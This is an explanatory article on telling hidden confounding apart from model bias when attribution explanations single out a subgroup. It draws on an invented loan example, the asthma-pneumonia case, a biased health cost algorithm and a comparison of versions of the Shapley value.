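# Hidden Confounding or Model Bias: Interpreting Explanations That Single Out a Subgroup

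## What it means for an explanation to single out a group

A predictive model is a computer program that uses recorded facts about a case, called features, to estimate an unknown outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a patient has pneumonia. Most models now come from machine learning, in which software fits them to past cases with known outcomes. The resulting rule is often too complicated for anyone to read. An explanation is any account of why a model gave a particular output. It may be a set of numbers assigned to features, a readable term inside a simple model, or a language model's own written reasoning.

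Explanations sometimes show that a feature affects a model's predictions very differently for one group of people than for everyone else. The group may differ in some way that nobody recorded, or the model may treat the group unfairly. Both can be true, and there are other possible causes.

### Attributions and subgroups

Many explanations are attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature, measured from a baseline such as the prediction for an average case. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default above the average, the attributions divide the excess among income, debt and the other features. These contributions depend on the baseline, so an applicant's debt can raise the prediction relative to the average applicant and lower it relative to the average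 rejected one. The SHAP value, a popular kind of attribution, averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added.

A pattern is specific to a subgroup when a feature's average attribution inside the group differs from its average outside it. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) instead compares the average inside the group with the average over the whole dataset. The subgroup may be demographic (young men, Black patients) or behavioural (people who use their cards at night). The calculation is the same for both, but behaviour usually has causes of its own, such as a job or a family situation, so unrecorded factors have more ways to influence the pattern.

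Average attributions can also differ between groups when the model applies the same rule to everyone. A linear model, for example, multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) explain in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that, for such a model, one standard version of the SHAP value is the weight times the difference between a person's value and the average value. The weight is the same for everyone, but if young applicants use their cards at night more often than older ones, the two groups' average attributions for night-time use will still differ. So an analyst who wants to know whether the model applies a different rule to a group has to compare people with similar values of the feature.

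### A bank and its younger applicants

Suppose a bank fits a model to its past loans to predict recorded defaults. The features include age, income and how often the applicant uses a card at night. An analyst computes attributions and finds that night-time card use counts heavily against applicants under 25 and hardly at all against older ones, even among applicants who use their cards at night equally often.

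The case is invented, but the age group is a realistic choice. *Credit Scores* (2024) documents that credit scores misclassify younger and low-income borrowers more than others. It suggests that the reason may be the high weight on new credit and on length of credit history, which is necessarily short for a 22-year-old.

At least five things could lie behind the bank's pattern.

The bank's data may be missing a confounder, a factor that influences both a feature (or group membership) and the outcome, and so links them without either causing the other. A confounder is hidden if nobody recorded it. For example, many young people who use their cards at night may work irregular shifts in bars and warehouses. The shifts move their spending into the night and make their income unsteady, which leads to missed payments. Older night-time users might mostly be salaried hospital staff, whose late spending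 is not tied to unsteady income. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) includes causal diagrams with this structure, in which an unobserved factor affects the outcome and is distributed differently across subgroups, so the same recorded features go with different risks in different groups.

The fault may instead lie in the model. Young people who use their cards at night may repay as reliably as other young people but still get lower scores, for example because the fitting software extended a pattern in a few bad loans to the whole group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) illustrates unwarranted treatment with two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model lowers one applicant's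 score more for debt and raises the other's more for income. A check on approvals alone would miss this difference.

A third possibility is that the records are less accurate for one group than for others. When the error is in the recorded outcome, this is called label bias. For example, the bank's fraud team might review young customers' accounts after night-time purchases, and so notice late payments on those accounts sooner and enter them as defaults. The model's predictions would then partly reflect which accounts the team reviews. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives a medical example, in which a language model generates disease labels from radiology reports and does so less accurately for reports in some languages. Features can also be recorded less accurately for one group. If the bank's mobile app stamps purchases with the hour of processing,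 and mostly young customers use the app, some of their daytime purchases will be recorded as night-time ones.

The difference may also be real. Late-night spending might push a young customer with little savings into arrears, while an older customer with more savings can absorb it. In that case the spending itself raises the risk for the young, and a model that ignored this would predict less accurately. Chang and colleagues recount a hypothetical example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which schools steer bright minority students towards mathematics and bright majority students towards finance. A model that looks for talent among finance students will find most of it but overlook the minority's. Applying the same rule to everyone is unfair here, and a model that gave mathematics more weight for minority students would be an improvement. A real difference can still have an unjust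 cause. In another of Jones and Glocker's examples, unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one group.

Finally, the pattern may come from the explanation method or from too few cases. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) construct an example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast both raise the reading. Breakfast has no connection with diabetes in this example, but the Shapley values (the quantity behind SHAP) make a large breakfast look protective. This happens because, once the reading is known to be high, a large breakfast accounts for it and diabetes becomes less likely. Martin and Haufe could spot the error only because they knew how the reading arises. The choice of method also matters. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank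 correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that patients over 80 fared worst in one of their datasets, against the trend elsewhere, and warned that small numbers may partly explain this. Only 37 of that age group's test images were labelled "no finding", meaning no diagnosed disease.

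These possibilities are hard to tell apart using the data alone. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that different types of bias in data, including measurement bias and omitted-variable bias, may have very similar effects.

### Confounders, mediators and proxies

Part of the difficulty is that a third factor can be related to the group and the outcome in several ways, and a column in a dataset does not show which one applies.

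Age is a confounder in the chest X-ray study just mentioned. It largely determines who has Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, and it affects who is ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore left Medicare patients out of their comparison of insurance groups.

A mediator is a factor through which group membership or a feature affects the outcome. In the bank's case, savings could be a mediator, because young people have had less time to save and small savings make default more likely. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulate populations in which the group affects the outcome only through a mediator.

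A proxy is a recorded feature that carries information about group membership or about an unrecorded factor. The chest X-ray researchers had no data on patients' incomes, so they used insurance type, which they call an imperfect proxy. Medicaid is the American public insurance for people on low incomes, so patients who have it are often poor.

What an analyst should hold constant depends on this distinction. Comparing groups at equal values of a confounder removes a misleading link, but doing so with a mediator removes part of the effect under study. For example, young and old applicants with equal savings may default equally often, even though youth raised the risk by lowering savings. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) warns that conditioning on a proxy for the group may hide a disparity altogether.

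### What "bias" means

The word "bias" is ambiguous. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define it as any difference in a model's performance for or against a subpopulation. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, reviewed 415 papers and found two senses in wide use. In one, a model is biased if it performs better for some groups than for others, like a face recognition system that is more often right about men than about women. In the other, a model is biased if its predictions depend on the group, like a loan system that approves men more often. Some papers present one problem as their motivation and then address the other.

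*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard, based on explanations. A second model is trained to guess a person's group from the attributions alone, and if it does better than chance, the original model is counted as treating the groups unequally. This test can find differences that a comparison of predictions would miss, because two features can count in opposite directions in two groups and cancel out in the total. But it also flags a linear model that applies the same weights to everyone, if the groups differ in a feature the model uses. Chang and colleagues are more cautious about what a gap in explanations establishes. They note that the gap may partly come from correlation between the feature and the traits that define the group, and they offer their method as an aid to investigation "rather than as definitive proof of bias".

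Their caution seems right, since a gap can arise in many harmless or merely puzzling ways. From here on, model bias means that the model treats a subgroup in a way the outcome of interest does not warrant. For the bank, that outcome is actual repayment, regardless of what its files record. A model that reproduces the fraud team's premature defaults is therefore biased, even if it fits the records well. If young night-time card users do default more often, a model that marks them down by a corresponding amount is not biased in this sense.

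A model that learns the association exactly as it stands in the data can still do harm. In the shift-work story, a 23-year-old with a permanent hospital job who buys dinner after a late shift would get the score of someone with unsteady work and lose the loan. The link is in the data because of the hidden confounder, but the applicant is refused because the model uses it. Pfohl and colleagues point out that fairness depends on what happens when people act on a model's predictions, and that even accurate models can do damage. So a hidden confounder and model bias can both be present. The same model could also exaggerate the confounded link, penalising young applicants more than their repayment justifies, and then both descriptions would be fully true. Or the link might hold only while bars and warehouses employ mostly young people. The model would then be relying on a shortcut, a correlation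 that helps in the training data but is not a sound basis for the task.

### Two questions

It helps to ask separately whether the model responds to the group and why the data link the group to the outcome. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world, and argue that research on explanations often conflates the two. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) distinguishes explaining a prediction, such as a patient's risk of dying from sepsis, from identifying which recorded factors distort an estimate of a treatment's effect.

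An analyst's choice of SHAP version also tends to favour one question over the other. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from an American health survey of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. SHAP values that break the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit, while those that keep the correlations gave it some, because it is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues call the zero "true to the model" and the non-zero credit "true to the data", and they recommend being true to the model when a bank explains a refusal. Being true to the data still does not settle the second question because, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, inferences of this kind reveal only associations without further assumptions.

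Experiments on the model can help show whether it responds to the group. In an input swap, the analyst changes only the age on an application and records how the score changes. If the penalty for night-time card use disappears when the age changes from 23 to 40, the pattern is not an artifact of the attribution method. A null result is weaker evidence, because the model may be using a short credit history as a proxy for youth. The analyst can also retrain the model or alter its internal state, which may contain information about age even if the model doesn't use it. None of these experiments show whether young people who use their cards at night default more often, or why.

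The bank needs evidence about its customers and its own staff for that. It can compare younger and older applicants after making them alike in other recorded factors, which is called adjustment, but it cannot adjust for a factor that nobody recorded. Someone has to ask the customers about shift work or obtain their employment records, and ask the people who enter defaults whether they enter any prematurely.

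## Two cases settled by finding out how the data arose

Finding out how the data arose settled two American medical cases. In one, doctors explained why asthma appeared to protect people from dying of pneumonia. In the other, researchers compared a commercial model's scores with patients' health records and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

### Asthma and pneumonia

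In the mid-1990s a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, which are flexible but very hard to interpret. The project also tried a program that produces if-then rules. One of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than patients in general.

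Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the team asked the project's doctors about the rule. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and get to a doctor faster.

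Two decades after the project, Caruana and colleagues fitted a modern readable model to some of its data. The dataset has 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and 46 features, including age, blood pressure and history of asthma. The model is a generalised additive model with a few pairwise terms:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a constant that sets the average prediction, and each fⱼ is a curve showing one feature's contribution. The last sum covers ten pairs of features, such as age and cancer, whose joint contribution differs from the sum of their separate ones. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of dying, so a term that adds 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A reader can plot all 56 terms and see exactly how much each contributes to any prediction.

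Unlike SHAP values, the plotted terms are the model itself, so the explanation method cannot have created the pattern. The asthma term was negative, so the model does respond to the group, lowering the predicted risk of anyone with a history of asthma. The doctors had to explain why the data linked asthma to lower risk.

The problem did not show up in the accuracy figures. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Logistic regression, a simpler model with one fixed weight per feature, reached 0.843, and the additive model with pairwise terms reached 0.858, the best of the five models they compared. The asthma pattern helps a model on this test because the test patients received the same kind of care as the training patients. Logistic regression also learned the pattern, so it was not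 specific to one kind of model.

### Right for insurers, wrong for admissions

Intensive care is a mediator missing from the model's features, because asthma leads to intensive care, which leads to survival. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns like this one as confounding, but intensive care is not a hidden confounder here because it does not cause asthma. Confounding would be the right word if the question were whether intensive care saves lives, because the severity of an illness affects both who gets intensive care and who dies.

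The distinction matters because a prediction that depends on a mediator stops being true when the mediator changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of asthmatic pneumonia patients would die if sent home, that 6% die in intensive care, and that 95% go to intensive care. Then about 7% die overall, well below the average for pneumonia patients, and a model that predicts 7% is correct. But if a hospital sent these patients home because of that prediction, 25% of them would die.

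Caruana therefore argues that whether the model is right depends on its use. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under existing care should keep the asthma term, because it makes the forecast more accurate. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without admission, and for that purpose the term is dangerous. Whether the term counts as model bias likewise depends on the outcome of interest, since the lower score is warranted for death under existing care but not for death without hospital treatment.

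The evidence for the doctors' explanation is thinner than one might expect for such a well-known case. In Caruana's account, the doctors said that the rule was "probably" a true pattern and that most asthmatic patients had probably gone straight to hospital, possibly to intensive care. Neither account gives the number who did.

Another possible explanation is that doctors admitted asthmatic patients with mild pneumonia whom they would otherwise have sent home. The records cover inpatients at 78 hospitals, according to Lengerich and colleagues, who used the same data. If doctors did admit milder cases, the asthmatic patients in the data died less often partly because they were less ill when they arrived. The model's other features capture some of that difference in severity, but perhaps not all of it. Under either explanation, asthmatic patients did well because doctors took their asthma seriously,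 and it would be a mistake for doctors to stop doing so.

### Repairing the model

The simplest repair is to edit the term. In logistic regression, the team could change the weight on asthma from negative to positive, or to zero. In the additive model, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it does not raise or lower predictions overall, because each term averages zero over the training data. But it leaves asthmatic patients with the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if asthma is dangerous. Redrawing the term requires a number for the extra risk, which the data do not contain.

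Caruana and colleagues list three possible repairs for a neural network: retraining it without asthmatic patients, removing the asthma feature, or recording every asthmatic patient as a death. The last would make the model cautious, but they concede that it confuses care with death. If the asthma feature were removed, a retrained model could use wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also among the 46 features, as proxies for asthma. Caruana came to reject this repair. In his 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he recommended keeping troublesome features during training and editing their terms once it is clear what the model has learned from them.

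The team could have corrected the neural network's error about asthma, but decided not to use the network because they could not tell what other errors it had. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

The worry was reasonable, because the additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. Lengerich and colleagues later found that, with the other recorded factors held equal, the odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. The results did not depend on the type of model. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with chest pain or lung disease also got earlier and more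 aggressive care, but said that this needed further investigation. So only the explanation for asthma has even the doctors' testimony to support it, while the explanation for the other two conditions is an analogy with asthma.

### Looking for the marks of treatment

An unexpected pattern in a readable model is often the result of treatment, but sometimes it comes from the way staff record data. The heart-rate term in the pneumonia model showed high risk at both extremes and the same risk everywhere between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. The records used 0 for any rate that was normal or unmeasured, and 91% of patients had a 0.

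Jumps at round numbers are a more specific clue. A blood pressure of 200 has no special biological meaning, but doctors may use it as a threshold. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) presents a readable model of deaths in intensive care in which the risk rises as systolic blood pressure approaches 175, 200 and 225, and drops a little just above each value. The paper suggests this is because doctors probably start more aggressive treatment at these levels.

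Lengerich and colleagues turned this idea into a search method. They first simulated patients whose underlying risk changed smoothly with a blood measurement, and whose doctors treated them once the measurement passed a threshold. They varied the benefit of the treatment and how strictly the doctors followed the threshold. When doctors followed it strictly, the observed risk could jump suddenly. When they followed it loosely, the observed risk formed a hump, peaking near the threshold and then falling.

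They then wrote a statistical test for each shape. The test for jumps replaces a step in the fitted curve with a straight line and measures how much worse the curve then fits the recorded deaths. The test for humps detects points where the curve changes direction. It excludes dips, because a dip usually marks the healthy range.

They applied the method to three sets of intensive-care records collected over three decades at a single hospital. The newest set covers 76,540 hospital stays and includes treatments, so they could check their explanation. One of the humps was for creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The risk of death was highest at moderately high levels, between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and lower at even higher levels. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, in which a machine does the work of the kidneys, rose sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL.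 Sodium showed a similar pattern. Patients above 155 mEq/L were less likely to die than patients at 145, and doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high levels.

This is better evidence than the asthma case had, because the treatment records show care changing at about the levels where the risk changes. It still isn't proof, because other things may change at the same threshold, such as how closely nurses watch a patient. Lengerich and colleagues accept that prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, will be needed to establish a causal link. They also warn that sparse data can produce apparent jumps.

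In the pneumonia data, the risk linked to blood urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney trouble, changes more sharply at 40 mg/dL for men than for women, whose risk rises continuously between 30 and 50. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that doctors followed the threshold more strictly when treating men. If so, a model that gives the same test result a different weight for men and women is reproducing a difference in how doctors treated them. But they inferred this from the shapes of the two curves, and checked treatment records only for the intensive-care patients.

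### Predicting cost instead of illness

The second case concerns the commercial models that American health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for programmes of extra help, such as dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, companies and health systems apply such models to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of them. The case did not start from a suspicious explanation. The model's inputs are the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. They do not include race, so no attribution could have pointed to it.

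Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital and linked them to the patients' medical records. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment in the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score. The true gap in chronic conditions may be wider, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and the Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits.

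The model's makers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. They do, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost, and so the same score.

An audit comparing predicted with recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The scores were about equally accurate for both groups because the model predicted cost, and a perfect predictor of cost would have had the same fault. Finding the fault requires comparing the scores with a measure of health that does not depend on spending.

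In the terms used here, this is label bias. The recorded costs are accurate, but they understate how ill Black patients are. The model is also biased, because its purpose was to find people who need care. As with asthma, the recorded outcome depends on the care patients received as well as on their condition. Asthmatic patients looked low-risk because they got a lot of care and survived. Black patients got less care, so they cost less and also looked low-risk.

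To test whether the choice of outcome was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, on the same patients and without race as a feature, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients as a share of the top 3% |
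|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the predicted outcome from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the model became only somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Since everything else stayed the same, the change of outcome must have caused the difference. This experiment is more informative than any evidence in the asthma case, where nobody could retrain the model on the deaths that would have occurred without hospital care.

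The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients of its own and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They did not need to change the training procedure or the features.

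Adding features can also make a model worse when the recorded outcome is only a stand-in for the real one, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Their example is a model that predicts arrest in place of crime. Suppose that, among people who are otherwise alike, those in one neighbourhood commit fewer crimes but get arrested more often because more police patrol there. Adding the neighbourhood to the model would improve its predictions of arrest and worsen its predictions of crime. In such cases, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise leaving the feature out. This need not conflict with Caruana's advice to keep troublesome features in, which is meant to help people find out what a model has learned before anyone uses it.

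### What outside evidence can settle

Many causal explanations can fit the same dataset. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, conclude that a modeller has to draw on experiments and expert knowledge as well as the data. In medicine, the most useful outside evidence comes from records of care, better measures of the outcome, and randomised trials.

Records of care can show whether doctors treated a group differently. If few of the asthmatic patients had gone to intensive care, the records would have contradicted the doctors' explanation. But if every patient received the care, records cannot show what would have happened without it. Caruana gave an example in a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with a certain heart condition, its data contain no untreated patients, so no model trained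 on those data can learn how risky it would be to stop the aspirin. The pneumonia data have a similar gap, since everyone in them was an inpatient.

A better measure of the outcome can expose label bias, as the chronic conditions did, or show that the accepted measure was faulty. A presentation published by the National Academies describes a study of knee pain in which one group of patients reported more pain than another, even when doctors had graded their X-rays as equally severe. This suggested that the cause lay outside the knee. The researchers then trained a model on the same kind of X-rays to predict the patients' own pain reports instead of the doctors' grades. Among patients with equal scores from this model, much of the gap in reported pain disappeared, so the X-rays contained signs of the extra pain that the standard grades did not reflect.

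New measures have their own difficulties. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health has no single, precise measure. They also had to check that the care programme had not improved its patients' health by much. If it had, patients with high scores would have looked healthier than the model predicted, much as the asthmatic patients did. Outsiders can rarely get the data, because companies keep most such models secret. The researchers call it a rare opportunity to have had the model's inputs, outputs and training objective, as well as data on the patients' later health.

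A randomised trial can show what a treatment does, because chance alone decides who gets it. A trial that admitted some asthmatic pneumonia patients and sent others home would give hospitals the information they need, but it would endanger the patients sent home. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomise care just to collect better data.

Researchers sometimes look for a natural substitute for random assignment, called an instrument, which affects who gets a treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients* used the deciding physician's main specialisation as its instrument. Of 8,201 patients whom doctors considered for intensive care, 82.3% were admitted. The method balanced the two groups adequately but found no significant effect of admission on deaths in hospital. This is a reason not to assume that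 intensive care explains every group that does surprisingly well, but it does not refute the doctors' explanation of the asthma pattern. The study covered critically ill patients in general, and the method uses only the variation in admissions that comes from the instrument, so it can easily miss a real effect.

Obermeyer and colleagues cite some randomised evidence on why Black patients cost less. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. So the relationship between doctor and patient affects how much care Black patients use, although the trial does not show how much of the $1,801 this explains. Poverty probably also contributes, for example through transport problems or jobs that leave no time for appointments.

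The bank from the earlier example could run an experiment more easily than a hospital. Like the hospital with its aspirin policy, the bank has one-sided data, because it sees repayments only from applicants it lent to. It could lend small sums to a random selection of the young night-time card users its model would refuse, and record how many repay. This would cost the bank some money and show whether the low scores are warranted, though not whether shift work was the reason.

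## Why a model and its explanation cannot settle the question

The bank needs outside evidence because different causes can produce the same records. When they do, the fitted model and every explanation of it are also the same. A few invented figures for the loan example can show this.

### Three worlds with the same records

Suppose the bank lent money to 1,000 applicants under 25. Of these, 400 were night-time card users, and the bank recorded 130 of them (32.5%) as defaulting. It recorded 90 of the other 600 (15%) as defaulting, so the recorded default rate across all 1,000 was 22%. For simplicity, assume that these applicants are alike in every other recorded feature.

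In World A, the hidden confounder is unstable income, which the bank did not record. 300 of the 400 night-time users and 100 of the 600 other applicants have unstable incomes. People with unstable incomes default 40% of the time and people with steady incomes 10% of the time, regardless of when they use their cards. So 120 + 10 = 130 of the night-time users default, and 40 + 50 = 90 of the others.

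In World B, the records are wrong. 60 night-time users and 90 others really default, which is 15% of each group. But the fraud team, which reviews accounts after night-time purchases, mistakenly records another 70 night-time users as defaulters.

In World C, the records are right and there is no confounder. Night-time spending itself pushes people into arrears. Of the 400 night-time users, 130 defaulted, but only 60 would have defaulted if the group had not used their cards at night.

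A model fitted to these records predicts a 32.5% risk for night-time users and a 15% risk for the others. Since card use is the only feature that varies, its attribution is the prediction minus the 22% average, which gives +10.5 points for a night-time user and −7 points for anyone else. Swapping a night-time user's input from "yes" to "no" lowers the prediction by 17.5 points. These numbers are the same in Worlds A, B and C.

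The fitting software receives only the records, so identical records produce an identical model, apart from any randomness in the fitting. Anything an analyst then computes from the model and the records will also be identical, even if the analyst retrains the model or inspects its internal state. A million applicants in the same proportions would be no more informative than a thousand. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) makes a similar point about statistical measures of fairness, which cannot distinguish between the causal mechanisms behind a disparity even with unlimited data.

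The analyst knows how much the model responds to night-time card use, but the bank needs more information to learn why the data link night-time card use to default.

| World | Outside fact that would identify it | Does the 32.5% prediction match the true risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A: unstable income | Employment records show that, among people with equally steady incomes, night-time users default no more often than others | On average, yes, but the 100 night-time users with steady incomes have a risk of only 10% |
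| B: wrong records | Payment histories show that 70 of the 130 recorded defaulters did not default | No, the true risk is 15% |
| C: night-time spending causes default | In a trial, fewer people default when the bank blocks their cards at night | Yes |

The trial has to count actual missed payments, because in World B a block on night-time purchases would reduce the defaults in the bank's files by giving the fraud team fewer accounts to review. The bank might then conclude that it was in World C. The experiment suggested earlier, in which the bank lends small sums to people its model would refuse, would show whether the bank was in World B. It could not distinguish World A from World C, because 32.5% of night-time users actually default in both.

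The model is biased, in the sense used here, only in World B. In World A, it still treats some individuals badly. It predicts more than three times the actual risk for the 100 night-time users with steady incomes, and it predicts a 15% risk for the 100 other applicants with unstable incomes, whose actual risk is 40%. A real bank's situation could also be a mixture of these worlds, for example with 35 mistaken entries and a weaker confounder.

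Audits based on explanations cannot settle the question either. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends the test described earlier, which checks whether a second model can predict a person's group from the attributions. In the loan example, the second model would predict the group perfectly, because every night-time user has an attribution of +10.5 and everyone else has −7. The result would be the same whether the cause was unstable income, bad records or the spending itself.

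### Two versions of the Shapley value

With only one feature, there is no credit to divide. With several, an analyst needs a rule for dividing it, and SHAP uses a formula from game theory. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The function v(S) is the model's expected output when the analyst knows only the features in S. The second bracket is therefore the change in expected output on learning feature i as well. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. For a night-time user in the loan example, n is 1 and S can only be empty, so the formula reduces to 32.5 − 22 = 10.5.

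A model needs a value for every feature, so to compute v(S) the analyst must fill in the missing ones. There are two main ways to do this:

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here f is the model, E is an average over the data, x_S is the person's known values, and X_rest is the missing features. The conditional version fills in the missing features with values typical of people who share the known ones, while the interventional version draws them from the whole population. If the analyst knows only that an applicant is 22, the conditional version fills in the short credit histories of other 22-year-olds. The interventional version fills in histories from customers of all ages, including some longer than 22 years.

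*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much this matters with a small example. The model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, ignores its second input. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are equally likely to be 0 or 1. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the expected outputs are as follows.

| Known features | v, conditional | v, interventional |
|---|---|---|
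| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because it reveals x₁. Learning x₂ after x₁ adds nothing, so x₂ gets a Shapley value of 0.25, the average of 0.5 and 0, although the model never uses it. In the interventional version, x₂ adds nothing in either order and gets 0, while x₁ gets the full 0.5.

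In a subgroup analysis, x₂ might be age and x₁ the length of credit history. A conditional attribution for age would then not be evidence that the model uses age.

The interventional version has a weakness in the same example, because it relies on the model's output for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a combination that never occurs. Three models that output x₁, x₂ and the average of the two would agree on every real case, so no accuracy test could distinguish them. But the interventional version gives x₂ a credit of 0, 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, while the conditional version gives it 0.25 every time. When two features are closely correlated, an interventional attribution may therefore depend on which of several equally accurate models the software happened to produce.

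### True to the model or true to the data

The original SHAP method defined its values conditionally but approximated them interventionally, because the conditional averages are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was the right definition, and they worried about other researchers' attempts to improve SHAP by making it more faithfully conditional. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the inputs the program receives. A real 22-year-old cannot have a 30-year credit history, but anyone can enter that combination into the program. The inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the real characteristics, so an explanation of the program should describe what happens when someone sets the inputs by hand.

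Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management. They objected that the interventional version tests a model on cases that never occur in the data, which can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions, including the conditional version's need for an additional model of how the features are related.

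Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between being true to the model (interventional) and true to the data (conditional) depends on the purpose. In one of two supporting experiments, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They let each hypothetical applicant change up to ten features to their average values, starting with those with the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster when applicants followed the interventional values than when they followed the conditional ones. This result is nearly true by construction, because interventional values measure the effect of changing inputs by hand, but that effect is also what a refused applicant wants to know.

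In the other experiment, on biological discovery, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. They fitted a linear model that tends to pick one feature from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. A second linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with interventional values as the first did with conditional ones. It took seconds to fit, while computing the conditional values took six hours.

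*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the interventional version has since become the usual one in research and in the most popular software. This version helps show whether a model responds to a group, since a non-zero interventional value means at least that the model uses the input.

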